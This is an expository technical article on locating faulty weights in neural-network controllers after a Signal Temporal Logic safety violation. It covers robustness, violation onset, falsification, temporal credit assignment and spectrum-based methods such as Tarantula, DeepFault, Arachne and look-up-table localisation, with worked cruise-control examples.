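# Finding the faulty weights in a neural-network controller after a safety violation

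## Neural-network controllers and the specifications they break

A cyber-physical system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a computer, called the controller, that senses and steers it. The plant might be a car, an engine or a tank of water. Engineers traditionally design controllers by hand, often using PID control, which corrects an error based on its present size, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Some now train a deep neural network (DNN) instead. In *AUTOREPAIR*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023) point to several domains where such networks outperform traditional controllers.

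When a system with a DNN controller breaks a safety requirement, engineers can't read through the controller line by line or block by block as they could a hand-written one, and they can't tell which of the network's weights to change by looking at them. Fault localisation tries to find the responsible weights, or at least to rank the parts of the network by how likely each is to have caused the failure.

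### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control is the usual example. A car, called the ego car in the literature, has to keep a safe distance from the lead car it follows. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the ego car as the plant and the lead car as part of the environment. At each instant t, the controller receives the external input u(t), which is the lead car's speed and position, and the plant's state x(t), which is the ego car's speed and position. The network uses these to compute a control action c(t), a single number that sets the ego car's acceleration. The ego car's state then changes, and the controller takes a new reading.

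The networks considered here make decisions such as how hard to accelerate. Lyu, Li and colleagues leave out perception networks, such as those that recognise objects in camera images, because engineers can test and debug those in isolation. One pass through the network is an inference. At ten decisions a second, a 50-second drive takes 500 inferences, and each action changes the readings the network uses for its next decision. An outside observer sees only an output signal v(t), which for cruise control includes the gap between the cars.

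### Layers, weights and biases

The controllers are mostly fully connected networks: numbers enter at an input layer, pass through several hidden layers, and leave as the control action. Each hidden layer consists of neurons, and every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. If Oᵢ₋₁ is the list of outputs from the previous layer, then layer i computes

Oᵢ = σ(Wᵢ Oᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

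Here Wᵢ is a table of weights, one for each connection between a neuron in the previous layer and a neuron in this one. The bias bᵢ adds a constant to each neuron's sum. The activation function σ then transforms each sum nonlinearly. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

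A neuron with inputs 2 and 0.3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2 computes the sum 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the second weight were −5 instead, the sum would be −0.3 and the neuron would output zero. With inputs 2 and 0, the change would make no difference. A bad weight can therefore have no effect for most of a drive and matter only in certain situations.

The networks in this research are tiny by current standards. In *SpectAcle*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work with controllers that have between 18 and 675 weights. They trained most of them to imitate a conventional controller, by recording its actions on 10,000 random input signals and fitting the network to predict those actions. (The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.) The fitting procedure minimises the error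 in the predicted actions without taking the safety requirement into account, so a network can match the conventional controller closely on average and still brake too late when late braking is dangerous.

### Writing the requirement down

Before anyone can call a drive a failure, the requirement needs an exact form. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Its smallest statements are comparisons, such as "the gap is at least 10 metres", and it combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each tied to a time interval. The simplest cruise-control requirement reads

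always[0, T] (gap ≥ 10),

where T is the length of the run. A single instant with a gap of 9.9 metres breaks it.

A yes-or-no verdict discards a good deal of information, since a gap that never fell below 40 metres and one that touched 10.1 both pass. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed graded verdicts for a related logic, and work on STL commonly cites Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, for its own version. The grade is the robustness, written ρ. It is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules build it up from the comparisons:

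- For a comparison such as gap ≥ 10, ρ is the difference, gap − 10.
- For "not φ", ρ changes sign.
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", ρ is the smaller of the two robustness values.
- For "always φ", ρ is the smallest value that φ takes in the interval.
- For "eventually φ", ρ is the largest value that φ takes in the interval.

(In continuous time the last two rules use the infimum and supremum, which play the part of smallest and largest.) Consider five readings of the gap, one per second:

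| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 18 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Gap − 10 | +8 | +3 | −1 | −3 | +1 |

The robustness of "always gap ≥ 10" is the smallest entry in the bottom row, −3, so the run violates the requirement by three metres. The robustness of "eventually gap ≥ 10" is +8. If a second requirement is that the speed always stay at or below 30, and the speed peaks at 28, that requirement has robustness +2, and the conjunction of the two has robustness min(−3, +2) = −3.

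The arithmetic is crude in two ways. It counts only the worst instant, so one second at seven metres scores the same as half a minute at seven metres. It also treats metres and metres per second as the same kind of quantity, comparing them directly when "and" joins a distance condition to a speed condition.

The specifications in the experiments are somewhat richer than the ten-metre rule. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues took four plants from the literature and gave them these six:

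| Plant | Specification |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Always in 0–50 s: gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × ego speed, and ego speed ≤ 30 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Always in 0–45 s: if gap < 12 + 1.4 × ego speed, then within 5 s gap ≥ 12 + 1.4 × ego speed |
| Engine fuel control | Always in 0–30 s: the air-to-fuel ratio deviates from its reference by at most 20% |
| Engine fuel control | Always in 10–28.5 s: if the deviation exceeds 10%, it returns to 10% or less within 1.5 s |
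| Steam condenser | Always in 30–35 s: pressure between 87 and 87.5 |
| Water tank | Always in 4–5, 9–10 and 14–15 s: water level within 0.86 of its reference |

The term 1.4 × ego speed allows for reaction time. At 25 metres per second, it raises the gap the first rule requires from 10 metres to 45.

### When a violation begins

The violation onset, τ, is the first moment at which a run is seen to break the specification. In the table of gaps, it is second 2, when the gap first reads below ten metres. The onset may not be the worst moment. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a "critical time", the instant that determines the robustness value, which is second 3 in the same table. Localisation methods use the onset, on the reasoning that the decisions that caused the violation must have come before it.

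For longer formulas, finding τ takes an algorithm. The SpectAcle experiments use trace diagnostics, from *Localizing faults in simulink/stateflow models with STL* by Bartocci, Ferrere and colleagues. This technique works down through the formula and collects the instants at which the individual comparisons make the whole formula false. Those instants form the violation episode, and τ is its start. A later paper, *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), presents a monitor that labels each instant as relevant or irrelevant to the violation while the system is running. In the table of gaps, seconds 2 and 3 would be relevant and second 4 would not. "Causation" in the title concerns the output signal, so an instant can be relevant even if no bad decision occurred in it.

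Onset is harder to define for the "recover within five seconds" rule. Suppose the gap falls below the threshold at second 20 and stays there. The violation becomes certain only at second 25, when the time for recovery has run out, but trace diagnostics would report an episode beginning at second 20. Lyu and colleagues describe τ in the SpectAcle paper both as the start of the episode and as the time when the specification is shown to be violated, and here those times are five seconds apart. If τ is second 20, a method that examines only the decisions before τ omits the five seconds in which the controller failed to recover.

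### Finding violations

The simplest way to look for failures is to run a suite of tests. In the SpectAcle experiments on cruise control, a suite has 100 tests. Each test is a random acceleration profile for the lead car, made of ten segments, each with a constant acceleration between −1 and 1. The safety rate is the share of tests in which the controller satisfies the specification.

Falsification is a more deliberate search that treats finding a failure as an optimisation problem. It looks for the input signal u that makes ρ as small as possible, and stops as soon as ρ drops below zero. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Each input is described by seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves, so the search runs over ten numbers. Full throttle at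 the first three settings and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42, which narrowly satisfies the speed limit. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which is a counterexample. The smallest-and-largest rules make ρ a jagged function of the input, so falsifiers generally use search methods that need no derivatives.

Some falsifiers also use information from inside the network. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), FalsifAI keeps a queue of inputs ordered by coverage, which measures how much of the network's behaviour over time the tests have exercised. It then searches near the promising inputs for others that give lower robustness.

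Falsification tools can now often find a violation on benchmark problems within a few hundred simulations. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report results on the benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification and falsification tools, which include four specifications for plants with neural-network controllers. FReaK, the best tool in the 2025 competition, broke all four in every one of its ten runs, averaging between 2 and about 192 simulations per specification. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' own falsifier, which asks a large language model to propose the inputs, broke the hardest of the four on its first simulation every time, but never broke two of the others within its budget of 100 simulations.

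The engineer ends up with an input signal, a record of the run and a negative number. In *CPSDebug*, Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2021) object that this is of little use for debugging. They add that trace diagnostics marks the part of the output that violates the specification but doesn't explain the violation in terms of the model's internal structure. For the cruise-control car, the engineer would learn that a certain pattern of braking ahead brings the gap down to seven metres, but nothing about which of the network's several hundred weights are at fault. In *AUTOREPAIR*, Lyu and colleagues likewise complained that research had concentrated on detecting dangerous cases and had paid little attention to diagnosis and repair.

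### The localisation problem

A fault-localization method takes as input a plant with a DNN controller, an STL specification φ, and a test suite in which some runs satisfy φ and others violate it. It must return a list of the network's weights or neurons, ranked from most to least suspicious and cut off at a length s that the user chooses. The method may inspect the network and record every neuron's output during every run.

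The suite needs both passing and failing tests because the methods look for parts of the network that are prominent in failing runs and inconspicuous in passing ones. SpectAcle ranks weights, since repair tools can alter them directly. Tactical, the method of Lyu, Li and colleagues, ranks neurons, and they call a neuron faulty if it is so poorly tuned that the whole system fails. A list of neurons could point to a wrong bias, because each bias belongs to a neuron, but a list of weights has no entry for it.

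All of this assumes that the controller's decisions caused the violation, as the SpectAcle and *AUTOREPAIR* papers both state openly. That means the plant works as designed, the sensors are accurate, and the specification is achievable. The SpectAcle experiments give decent support for the last point, because Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds until the conventional controller satisfied every specification on all the training inputs, which shows that at least one controller could meet them on those inputs.

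Outside such experiments, the assumption that the network is at fault can fail. The main example in *CPSDebug* is an aircraft elevator control system in which two position sensors on the left side break, one at second 2 and the other at second 4. The elevator then stops following the pilot's commands, and the visible output doesn't show that the sensors are the cause. If a neural network had been steering the elevator, a localisation method would still have sorted its weights and returned the top s. Neither SpectAcle nor Tactical checks whether the network is at fault, so an engineer has to rule out the sensors, the plant and the specification before relying on the ranking.

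## Why a violation cannot be pinned on one decision

Even when an engineer has ruled out the sensors, the plant and the specification, so that only the controller's decisions can explain a violation, no single decision can be identified as the mistake. The search for bad weights therefore can't start from a single inference. The following example of a drive, with invented numbers, shows why.

### A constructed example

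The ego car drives at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead car that holds 15 m/s. The gap must stay at or above 10 metres, and the ego car can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The controller makes ten decisions a second. It keeps the speed at 20 m/s until t = 5 s, then brakes fully.

The cars close at 5 m/s, so without braking the gap after t seconds is 40 − 5t metres. Full braking takes 2.5 seconds to remove that closing speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres during that time. The car must therefore start braking by t = 4.75 s, while the gap is still at least 16.25 metres.

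| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | The drive begins |
| 4.75 | 20 | 16.25 | Last moment at which full braking is enough |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | The controller starts full braking |
| 6.38 | 17.2 | 10 | The gap falls below 10 m (violation onset, τ) |
| 7.5 | 15 | 8.75 | Smallest gap |

The robustness is 8.75 − 10 = −1.25. For the last 1.38 seconds before the onset, the controller took the best action the car allowed. The error came earlier, when the gap was still well above the limit. Lyu and colleagues introduce *AUTOREPAIR* with a similar drive, in which the car slows too late and the repair makes it start braking earlier.

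Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the temporal credit assignment problem: an outcome arrives after many actions, and the learner has to work out which of them deserve the credit or the blame. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and the final move alone doesn't explain it. A common shortcut is to credit the most recent actions. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this reinforces actions merely because they sit close to the outcome, even when a much earlier one was responsible. In the braking example, the shortcut would put most of the blame on the fourteen decisions from t = 5.0 to 6.3 s, all of which were to brake as hard as possible. (One version of SpectAcle does give more weight to decisions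 near the onset.)

### The last moment at which braking still helps

After t = 4.75 s, nothing the controller does can prevent the violation. The equivalent situation with obstacles is known in robotics as an inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines as a state from which every path the vehicle can physically follow passes through a forbidden state. For cars, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes Time To Brake, the latest time at which braking still avoids a collision. If the ego car only had to avoid hitting the lead car, it could wait until just before t = 6.75 s to brake, so the ten-metre rule brings the deadline forward by two seconds.

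Engineers can compute such a deadline after the fact. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, replay a recorded trip and, at each moment, use an optimiser to check whether any sequence of accelerations and steering would have kept the car clear of the others, given where the others actually went. If no such sequence exists, the collision was already unavoidable. They adopted this test because the data contain no other objective measure of whether a moment was dangerous. Earlier evaluations relied on hand-made rules, and Yan and colleagues cite one that marks a moment as dangerous if the car is slower than the one ahead and is braking harder than 0.23 g. The ego car in the example can brake at only about 0.2 g, so that rule would mark no moment of the drive as dangerous.

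Replaying the drive requires assuming that the other vehicles would have driven the same way whatever the ego car did. That seems reasonable for a lead car over a few seconds. Yan and colleagues also use simplified equations of motion, which a solver can handle quickly. The search would take much more computation for an engine or a steam condenser that is available only as a complicated simulation.

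The violation onset gives a looser bound that takes less computation. Lyu and colleagues prove in the *AUTOREPAIR* paper that a correction can remove the whole violation only if it starts no later than the onset. In the braking example, this rule allows a correction starting at t = 6 s, more than a second after the last chance to avoid the violation.

### Three obstacles

In the Tactical paper, Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why fault localisation is harder for controllers than for networks such as image classifiers: temporal decision logic, lack of ground truth and non-modularity.

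With temporal decision logic, the system's behaviour depends on sequences of inferences. Lyu and colleagues say that a failure often comes from a series of control actions and can't be attributed to the action at one instant. The braking example seems at first to contradict them, because the decision at t = 4.7 s looks like the one to blame. The controller makes ten decisions a second, and that was the last one that could have prevented the violation by starting full braking.

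If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second at t = 4.7 s and every other command stays the same, the gap still falls to 9.29 metres. To prevent the violation that late, the decisions at 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 s have to change together. If the same tenth of a second of braking comes at the start instead, the car closes a little more slowly for almost five seconds, and the gap never falls below 10.23 metres. Changing any one of the first twelve decisions, up to t = 1.1 s, prevents the violation in this way. If the wrong decision is one whose change alone would have prevented the violation, there are twelve candidates, all made when the gap was over 34 metres and few people would call it a mistake not to brake. If it is the last one at which the violation could still be prevented, it is the decision at 4.7 s.

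Longer corrections give still more choice. Each of these would have kept the gap at exactly ten metres or more, if the car held the braking until the two speeds matched:

| Braking starts at (s) | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant braking needed (m/s²) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

Pignatelli and colleagues use the term "dilution of credit" for a related problem, in which many paths lead to the same good outcome and no single decision is common to all of them. There are likewise many ways to drive safely, so a failed drive can be compared with many different safe ones, and the decisions that count as wrong differ with each comparison.

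The choice of correction may matter in practice. *AUTOREPAIR* searches for corrections that raise the robustness while changing the control signal as little as possible. These aims conflict, so the search returns a set of corrections, and Lyu and colleagues have to pick one before retraining the network on the corrected runs. One of their cruise controllers had a safety rate of 97.4% on 1,000 test runs before repair. The rate fell to 76.0% when they picked the corrections that satisfied the specification by the smallest margin, and rose to 97.9% when they picked the corrections closest to the original commands. For a second cruise controller, which started at 84.1%, picking the smallest margin raised the rate to 96.7% and picking the smallest change lowered it to 81.9%. These results make it hard to argue that one kind of correction is the natural one. They don't isolate the effect of the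 choice, however, because Lyu and colleagues say that the quality of the retraining may have contributed to the first controller's drop.

The second obstacle Lyu and colleagues name is the lack of ground truth. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the test photograph's label, but a controller's individual decisions have no such labels. In the example, the controller didn't brake at t = 3 s, when the gap was 25 metres. If it had started full braking at 4.5 s, the gap would still have stayed above 11 metres. The same readings and the same action can therefore occur in both a safe drive and an unsafe one. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the general point with an agent that must pick up a key and later open a door, where picking up the key achieves nothing if the agent never goes to the door.

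Many of these networks learned by imitating a conventional controller, which can supply an action for any set of readings. A network can act differently from this controller without making an error, so the controller's actions are not reliable labels for the network's decisions. For example, a network may brake gently from the start where the controller would wait four seconds and brake harder, and both keep the gap above the limit. Networks trained by reinforcement learning may have no such controller for comparison.

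That leaves the specification, which SpectAcle (Lyu et al.) describes as an indirect ground truth. SpectAcle judges the decisions by whether the whole run satisfies the specification. This is sound but gives very little information. The controller in the example makes 64 decisions before the onset, and the specification gives one pass-or-fail result for all of them. The first 47 left time to recover. At the 48th, at t = 4.7 s, the controller missed its last chance to recover. The next two came too late to prevent the violation, and the last 14 were the best available.

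The remaining obstacle, non-modularity, is that engineers can judge the controller only while it is running the plant. If the ego car could brake at 3 m/s², full braking from t = 5 s would have kept the gap above 10.8 metres, and the same network would have passed. The SpectAcle paper treats the need to run the whole system as part of the missing ground truth, not as a separate obstacle.

Each decision also affects the next one through the plant. Suppose the controller brakes fully once the gap in metres is no more than 0.75 times the speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s the threshold is 15 metres, which the car reaches at t = 5 s, as in the example. If the car again brakes for a tenth of a second at the start, but the controller now sets the commands that follow, the speed drops to 19.8 m/s and the threshold to 14.85 metres. The controller then starts full braking only after t = 5.2 s,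 and the gap falls below ten metres again. The early braking prevented the violation only when the later commands stayed fixed. To find the effect of changing one decision, an engineer therefore has to rerun the system, which also changes the later decisions.

### Wrong decisions and wrong weights

To repair the network, an engineer needs to know which decisions were wrong and which weights made them wrong. In machine learning, tracing an outcome to actions is called temporal credit assignment, and tracing it to a network's individual parameters is called structural credit assignment. The survey by Pignatelli and colleagues covers only temporal credit assignment. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) says that structural methods, on their own, have difficulty capturing causes and effects several time steps apart.

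A single neuron can carry out the simple braking rule. It multiplies the speed by a weight of 0.75 and the gap by a weight of −1, adds the results, and triggers full braking unless the sum is negative.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Sum | Command | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20 | 25 | −10 | No braking | Harmless if braking follows in time |
| 4.8 | 20 | 16 | −1 | No braking | Too late |
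| 5.5 | 19 | 12.75 | +1.5 | Full braking | Best available |

The weight of 0.75 contributes to all three inferences and is no more active in the bad one than in the others. In a larger network, a weight may have no effect on some inferences, for example when ReLU sets its neuron's output to zero, but a weight that contributes to bad decisions will usually contribute to good ones too.

Even a complete list of the wrong decisions wouldn't identify the wrong weight. Any one of three changes would have made the car brake in time: raising the speed weight from 0.75 to 0.85, changing the gap weight from −1 to −0.9, or adding a bias of 2. At 30 m/s, the car would start braking at gaps of 25.5, 25 and 24.5 metres respectively, but nothing in the failed drive shows which of the three numbers was faulty.

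Methods differ in whether they identify decisions, weights or both. AUTOREPAIR searches for better decisions and then retrains the whole network, without identifying faulty weights. Other methods find the wrong decisions first and then trace them back to weights, using gradients or formal accounts of causation. SpectAcle and Tactical identify weights or neurons without first finding the wrong decisions. In the SpectAcle paper, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when the wrong decisions occurred. They argue that they can still measure how strongly each weight influenced the decisions before the violation began, and treat the most influential weights as more responsible.

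Influence alone can't show that a weight is faulty. In the braking example, 61 of the 64 decisions before the onset were either correct or harmless at the time, and a weight could rank highly because it influenced those. A method that ranks weights by influence also has to test whether the same weight is just as influential in drives that end safely.

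## The methods it grew from: program debugging, image classifiers and look-up tables

Comparing failing runs with passing ones is an old technique in software debugging. Code that runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones is a good place to start looking for the bug. Spectrum-based fault localisation uses these frequencies to calculate a suspiciousness score for each piece of code. Researchers adapted it to image classifiers and to conventional control software years before Lyu and colleagues applied it to neural-network controllers.

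### Scoring the statements of a program

A spectrum is a set of four counts for one part of a program, usually a single statement. The engineer runs the test suite, records which statements each test executes, and counts four things for every statement:

- EF: failing tests that execute it
- NF: failing tests that don't execute it
- EP: passing tests that execute it
- NP: passing tests that don't execute it

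A formula combines the counts into a suspiciousness score for each statement. Only the order of the scores matters, because the engineer inspects the statements from the highest score down.

Suppose a hand-written cruise-control program fails 5 of its 20 tests. Statement A is in the branch that handles a braking lead car, statement B is in the branch that handles a stationary lead car, and statement C reads the sensors in every run.

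| Statement | EF | NF | EP | NP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Six common formulas give these scores (the exponent in D* is adjustable, and is 2 here):

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | [EF/(EF + NF)] ÷ [EF/(EF + NF) + EP/(EP + NP)] | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ochiai | EF ÷ √[(EF + NF)(EF + EP)] | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
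| D* | EF² ÷ (EP + NF) | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Jaccard | EF ÷ (EF + NF + EP) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Kulczynski2 | ½ [EF/(EF + NF) + EF/(EF + EP)] | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Op2 | EF − EP/(EP + NP + 1) | 3.81 | 2.00 | 4.06 |

For statement A, Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that execute it, 4/5 = 0.8, with the share of passing tests that do, 3/15 = 0.2. Its score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Ochiai gives 4/√(5 × 7) = 0.68, D* gives 4²/(3 + 1) = 4, and Jaccard gives 4/(4 + 1 + 3) = 0.5. Kulczynski2 is the average of 4/5 and 4/7, and Op2 is 4 − 3/16.

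The formulas rank different statements first. Tarantula and Kulczynski2 rank B first because no passing test executes it. Op2 ranks C first because every failing test executes it. The second term of Op2 is always below 1, so it only separates statements with the same EF. The other three formulas rank A first.

The best formula depends partly on how many bugs the program has. If one faulty statement causes all five failures, every failing test must execute it, which rules out A and B. If there are several bugs, B could have caused two of the failures and something else could have caused the other three. Nobody knows in advance how many weights in a trained network are badly tuned, so it isn't obvious which formula suits a network.

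A high score doesn't prove that a statement is faulty, either. The statements in A's branch usually run together and so have the same counts, which gives a faulty line the same score as its harmless neighbours.

### Neurons that count as executed

A program usually runs only some of its branches on a given input, but a neural network uses every weight in every inference. If "executed" meant "took part in the calculation", every weight would have the same counts as statement C, and all the weights would tie in the ranking.

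*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) counts a neuron as executed when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. It runs labelled images through a trained classifier and builds the four counts for each hidden neuron, separately for each class of image. It then scores the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or D* (with exponent 3) and selects the top k. If two neurons tie, the one closer to the output ranks higher.

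DeepFault needs a correct label for every image, because the label determines whether a test passed or failed. Each test is a single inference, so it adds one to only one of a neuron's four counts. A 50-second drive has 500 inferences but only one verdict, and DeepFault has no rule for counting a neuron that is active in 200 of them.

The classifiers in the experiments had no known faulty neurons, so Eniser and colleagues tested the rankings indirectly. They slightly changed the pixels of correctly classified images to raise the outputs of the ten most suspicious neurons. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, accuracy on the changed images fell to between 13% and 40% with the suspicious neurons and to between 75% and 87% with random ones. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, accuracy fell to 20%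 with the neurons chosen by Tarantula and 16% with those chosen by Ochiai, against 79% with random ones. D* did worse than random selection on this network, with accuracy staying at 90%.

These results show that the neurons that Tarantula and Ochiai rank highest can push a network towards wrong answers, but they do not show that those neurons' weights are badly trained. A neuron that correctly detects loops in handwritten digits would also cause mistakes if someone altered an image of a 1 until that neuron became active.

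### Arachne and the gradient of the loss

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) ranks individual weights and then tries to repair them. It uses two quantities to locate the faulty weights. The first is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, which measures how quickly the loss changes when the weight does. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The second quantity, which SpectAcle also uses, is forward impact, an estimate of how strongly the weight influences the output.

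Arachne works as follows:

1. It collects the misclassified inputs and draws an equally large random sample of correctly classified ones.
2. For each weight, it computes the size of the gradient on both sets, and divides the value for the misclassified inputs by one plus the value for the correct inputs.
3. It does the same with forward impact.
4. It keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both results. Such a set is a Pareto front.

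Suppose three weights have gradient and impact scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5). The second scores higher than the third on both measures, so the third is eliminated. The first and second stay, since each scores higher than the other on one measure.

The "one plus" in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also weakens the comparison with correct inputs when the gradients are small. A weight with a gradient of 0.05 on misclassified inputs scores 0.05 if its gradient on correct inputs is zero, and 0.048 if that gradient is also 0.05. Arachne would hardly distinguish a weight that matters only for misclassified inputs from one that matters equally for both kinds.

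The repair step searches for new values for the selected weights. Each candidate repair gets one point for every input the network now classifies correctly and a fraction of a point for every other input. By default, the originally misclassified inputs count ten times as much as the others.

Arachne uses correct labels to separate misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones, to define the loss, and to score candidate repairs during its search. For a controller, the specification can separate safe runs from unsafe ones, but it doesn't give the correct action for a single inference, so the loss and its gradient can't be computed. Forward impact can still be computed, because it requires only the network and an input.

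In the first version of the paper, *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sohn, Kang and Yoo limited localisation to the weights of the last layer and chose among them without comparing against correct inputs. They made 30 repair attempts per network, each aimed at a single misclassified image, and succeeded in 20% of attempts on images of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on small colour photographs. When they chose weights at random instead, no attempt succeeded, and they concluded that localisation is a necessary step.

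That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The random method received as many weights as there were images to repair, so in this test it had only one. The full method could return several, which gave its search more freedom regardless of how well it chose them. In the revised version, Sohn and colleagues gave the alternatives as many weights as the full method returned on average. They also report that the repairs corrected 61.3% of similar mistakes on unseen inputs, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, an earlier repair method based on retraining.

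To test localisation directly, the Arachne paper had to create faults. It picked a weight at random from those with an above-average gradient to the output, added noise until at least 0.1% of the test inputs received a different answer, then checked how high Arachne ranked that weight. The threshold was this low because changing one weight has so little effect on a classifier. Choosing only from weights with above-average gradients gives some advantage to any method that ranks weights by influence.

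Sohn and colleagues explain that they needed artificial faults because a trained network's errors can't be traced to a definite place, as a programmer's mistake in code can. They also note that any trained network is expected to make some errors, and they leave open whether a network that misbehaves can be said to contain a fault at all.

### Blaming a look-up table for a whole run

Conventional controllers also contain tuned numbers, often in look-up tables. Such a table stores precomputed outputs for certain inputs, and the controller interpolates between them. If a braking table has entries for gaps of 10 and 20 metres, the command at 14 metres is 60% of the first entry plus 40% of the second. Engineers can spend many hours tuning these tables by hand.

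*Parameter Optimization in Control Software using Statistical Fault Localization Techniques* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same localisation problem for these tables: finding which entries to change after a run violates an STL specification. The method uses only the verdict on the whole run and a record of the table entries that the controller consulted. It is an early example of tracing a faulty sequence of decisions to a controller's parameters.

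A run may consult a table thousands of times, so they need a rule for how far each entry was involved. They propose three:

- **Any use.** The entry gets 1 if the controller used it at least once in the run, and 0 otherwise.
- **Nearness.** Entries near a consulted point also count, since neighbouring entries usually hold similar values. The involvement shrinks with distance and reaches zero beyond a chosen radius. The entry keeps the highest value it gets from any look-up in the run.
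- **Frequency.** The entry gets its average involvement over all look-ups. A value of 0.4 can mean that 40% of the look-ups used it.

The choice can change the ranking a great deal. In the braking example, the controller's decisions at 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9 seconds removed its last chance to avoid the violation. If the controller had taken its commands from a table and used one entry for those three decisions only, that entry would score 1 under "any use". Its frequency over the 64 decisions before the onset would be 3/64, or about 0.05. Deshmukh and colleagues average over the whole run, including the time after the onset, so their figure would be lower still.

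They also replace test counts with sums of robustness scores. A failing run with robustness −3 adds 75 times as much suspicion as one with −0.04, if the entry was equally involved in both. To keep narrow violations from having almost no effect, they suggest adding a constant to the size of every score. They use these sums in Tarantula, D* and a formula they call Kulczynski, which is D* with an exponent of 1 and differs from Kulczynski2.

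A separate method, the union model, looks for entries that failing runs used and that are farther than a chosen distance from every entry used in a passing run. It often returns nothing, but earlier work on programs found that the statements it did return were nearly always faulty.

Deshmukh and colleagues planted known errors in three systems and ran 100 random simulations of each:

| System | Entries | Planted error | Methods that ranked a faulty entry first | Methods that failed |
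|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model with a table for 1/x | 90 | 0.8 instead of 0.5 at x = 2 | Kulczynski with frequency, for both requirements | Tarantula and union gave no ranking |
| Toy plant with two state variables | 1,681 | 30 neighbouring entries at −2 times their correct value | Tarantula with nearness; union | Kulczynski and D* with frequency had no faulty entry in their top three |
| Chemical reactor | 8 | One gain with the wrong sign | Tarantula (Kulczynski and D* ranked it second) | Union gave no result |

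In the 1/x model, every test began with an input that swept across the whole table, so every run used every entry. The entries could no longer be distinguished by "any use", only by how often they were used, because failing runs spent more time near x = 2. Every run of a neural network likewise uses all of its weights.

Frequency failed on the second toy plant because of feedback. Once the controller used a wrong entry, the plant left its intended path, and every later look-up came from the region it had strayed into. The entries in that region were correct, but the controller used them often in failing runs. Any method that adds up activity over a run can fail in the same way, by ranking parameters that were active after an error above the one that caused it. Stopping the count when the violation begins helps only partly, since the plant may have strayed long before.

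The chemical reactor is weaker evidence, because chance alone would give first or second place among eight entries a quarter of the time. According to the abstract, the tool precisely located planted errors on "a suite of industrial case studies", but the reactor is the only system in the industrial group with a planted error.

In the others, the test was whether the results made sense to engineers. For a petrol engine's fuel controller, the rankings pointed to the higher engine speeds. The designers had built that part of the controller around 1,000 revolutions per minute, so poor performance at high speed was plausible. For a hydrogen fuel-cell vehicle, the tool highlighted low air flow and low pressure ratios, and the designers said they planned to improve the model there. Deshmukh and colleagues don't recommend a single ranking, and say guidelines for choosing one would require deep knowledge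 of the model.

### From a violated formula to a Simulink block

Engineers often build control systems in Simulink, a graphical tool in which they connect blocks such as sensors, gains and look-up tables. Its companion, Stateflow, adds state machines. Deshmukh's team used the STL formula only to score a run. In 2015, Ferrère, Maler and Ničković published trace diagnostics, a technique that uses the formula to identify which parts of the run matter. The SpectAcle experiments use this technique to find the violation onset.

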